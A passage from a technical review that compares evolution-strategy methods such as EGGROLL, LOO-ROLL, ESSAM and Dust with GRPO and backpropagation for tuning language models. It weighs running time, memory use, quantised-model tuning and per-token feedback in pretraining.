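| Model | Task | Equal evaluations | Equal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | Countdown | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | GSM8K | −4.8 | +24.9 |
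| Qwen3 1.7B | MATH-500 | −0.1 | +12.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | GSM8K | −1.1 | +14.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | MATH-500 | +0.6 | +8.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | GSM8K | −0.1 | +7.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | MATH-500 | +0.6 | +8.1 |

Halving the error barely improved results for the same number of evaluations. One likely reason is that Kaya and Hashemi kept EGGROLL's learning rate. According to Dailey and colleagues' analysis, a larger population helps mainly by allowing larger steps. The gains for the same running time come from additional updates. On MATH-500 with the 14-billion-weight model, LOO-ROLL averaged 523 updates in about 29 hours, while EGGROLL completed 200. Halving the evaluations accounts for about a twofold increase, so the software must also have saved time elsewhere. The experiments compared two forms of ES and showed that the mirrored pairs were wasteful, but they included no GRPO run.

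### Running time against GRPO

Sarkar and colleagues compared evolution strategies with GRPO by tuning RWKV-7, a family of recurrent language models, with three runs of each method for equal time on the same hardware. A recurrent model keeps a fixed-size summary of the text instead of a record that grows with every token, which leaves more memory for generating answers in parallel.

On one GPU, a 1.5-billion-parameter model could generate 1,024 answers at once with EGGROLL but only 64 with GRPO. In the same time, EGGROLL made 618 updates and GRPO made 915. If each update used one full batch, EGGROLL scored about 633,000 answers and GRPO about 59,000. EGGROLL reached 35% accuracy on Countdown, compared with 23% for GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, the batch size was 8,192 for EGGROLL and 256 for GRPO, and EGGROLL also did better on GSM8K.

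Here ES's lower memory use made it faster than GRPO, which is good evidence that ES can be faster in a realistic set-up. How general the result is depends on the RL set-up, since adapters or better sharding would have allowed GRPO larger batches. ES's advantage in how many answers it can generate in parallel should also be smaller on transformers, because they keep a record of the text in memory under both methods. On a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 transformer, EGGROLL matched RL's average accuracy, but the RL figures came from another paper, so running times can't be compared.

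Sarkar and colleagues also call GRPO infeasible for their 14-billion-weight model because of Adam's memory use. At 16 bytes per weight, full training needs 224 gigabytes, which is too much for one card. But they trained the model on 32 cards, and sharding the 224 gigabytes across them would take 7 gigabytes per card. The limit was probably in their software rather than in GRPO.

Sun and colleagues report training times that are less favourable to ES. On the smallest Qwen2.5 model, GRPO took 13.5 hours and ESSAM took 45. On the 7-billion-weight model, GRPO took 106 hours and ESSAM 107, and on the 8-billion-weight Llama model, GRPO took 105 and ESSAM 233. A faster version of ESSAM, with a smaller population for its extra step, cut its times to 27, 67 and 113 hours. Plain ES has only one population per iteration, so the ESSAM times don't apply to it directly. We also can't tell from these times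 which method used less computing in total, because that depends on how many cards each one used. The memory figures imply that GRPO needed at least three 80-gigabyte cards for the 7-billion-weight model, while ESSAM could have run on one card or many.

### Quantised models

Developers often quantise a model before using it, which means storing its weights as 8-bit or 4-bit integers. At 4 bits, 7 billion weights take 3.5 gigabytes. Since ES needs only ordinary runs of the model, it could in principle tune the quantised version in the same amount of memory.

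Rounding can erase ES updates when weights are stored as 8-bit integers. If the largest weight in one row of a matrix is 0.1, integers from −127 to 127 represent values about 0.0008 apart. With 30 copies and the usual learning rate, a typical ES update changes a weight by 0.00009, so it rounds to zero every time and the model never changes.

*Quantized Evolution Strategies* (Xu, Miikkulainen and Qiu, 2026) describes a method for tuning quantised language models, whose weights can change only in full steps. According to a 2026 summary of the same title from their laboratory at Cognizant, the method uses accumulated error feedback, which carries the rounded-off remainder forward until it is large enough to move the weight by a full step. Storing a precise remainder for every weight would use up the memory that quantisation saved, so the method relies on seed replay, which regenerates information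 from past seeds. Cognizant estimates that tuning takes roughly as much memory as running the model.

*Fine-tuning Quantized Neural Networks with Zeroth-order Optimization* avoids the rounding problem by leaving the integers unchanged and perturbing the scale factors that convert them back into ordinary weights. For a 4-bit model, this reduces memory use by a factor of more than 18 compared with full tuning in 16 bits. In *QuZO*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a related method with backpropagation on quantised models, and found a 2.94-fold saving on a 7-billion-weight Llama model. The quantised baseline is more relevant to someone short of memory, who would be unlikely to choose full 16-bit training.

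The optimiser's state can also use up the memory that evolution strategies save. After 8-bit quantisation, a 7-billion-weight RWKV model could no longer solve any GSM8K problems. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to restore some of that ability. They combined it with Adam and stored Adam's two averages per weight at 16 bits each. This adds 4 bytes for every 1-byte weight, or about 28 gigabytes on top of 7 gigabytes of weights.

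Large technology companies have shown some interest in this work. Three of Zhou's co-authors work at Amazon AGI, and one of Sarkar's works at Nvidia. Such research is weaker evidence than a frontier laboratory reporting that it had trained a released model with ES.

### Feedback on every token

ES doesn't suit every kind of training, even when large populations can be run efficiently. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, so there is a correct answer at every position. Sarkar and colleagues used ES to pretrain a small integer-only model with 1,048,576 copies. It reached a slightly lower loss than a transformer trained with backpropagation and plain gradient descent, but took around 180 times as many GPU-hours.

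*Dust* (Dahal, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more efficient way to pretrain without backpropagation. The method adds noise to the activations, the numbers that pass between layers, and draws new noise for every token, so a single pass over a million tokens tests a million perturbations. Dahal and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that, from a million tokens upward, Dust is 1,000 to 10,000 times as efficient as a transformer version of EGGROLL. Dust still needs substantially more computation than backpropagation to approach the same results.

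Part of the advantage comes from searching fewer dimensions. If a layer computes $y = Wz$, the gradient of the loss $\ell$ for its weights is

$$\nabla_W\, \ell = (\nabla_y\, \ell)\, z^\top$$

The program already knows the layer's input $z$, so it only has to estimate how the loss changes with the output $y$. For a layer of width 4,096, that means estimating 4,096 numbers instead of one for each of the 16.8 million weights. *Scalable Perturbation Learning for Online Self-Supervised Learning in Echo State Networks* (2026) gives this as the reason that adding noise to a layer's output produces a less noisy gradient estimate than adding it to the weights. Vemula and colleagues' action-space method has the same advantage.

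The rest comes from the dense feedback. In pretraining, Dust can match each token's noise with losses at individual tokens, while weight-space ES adds up the losses of all the tokens that one copy processes. Most of this extra information doesn't exist when a model is tuned on a single score. If an answer of 1,000 tokens gets one score, that score applies to all 1,000 sets of activation noise. By the earlier variance argument for shared scores, this could reduce Dust's advantage by a factor of about 1,000, which is as large as the lower end of the estimated advantage.

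Older research on small networks also found that results depend on the task. *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (2026) cites work by Züge and colleagues in which weight noise matched or beat activation noise, depending on the length of each trial and the task's effective dimension. Dust's estimated lead is therefore a good reason to doubt weight-space ES for pretraining, but it is weak evidence of how weight-space ES compares with other methods when a long answer receives one score.
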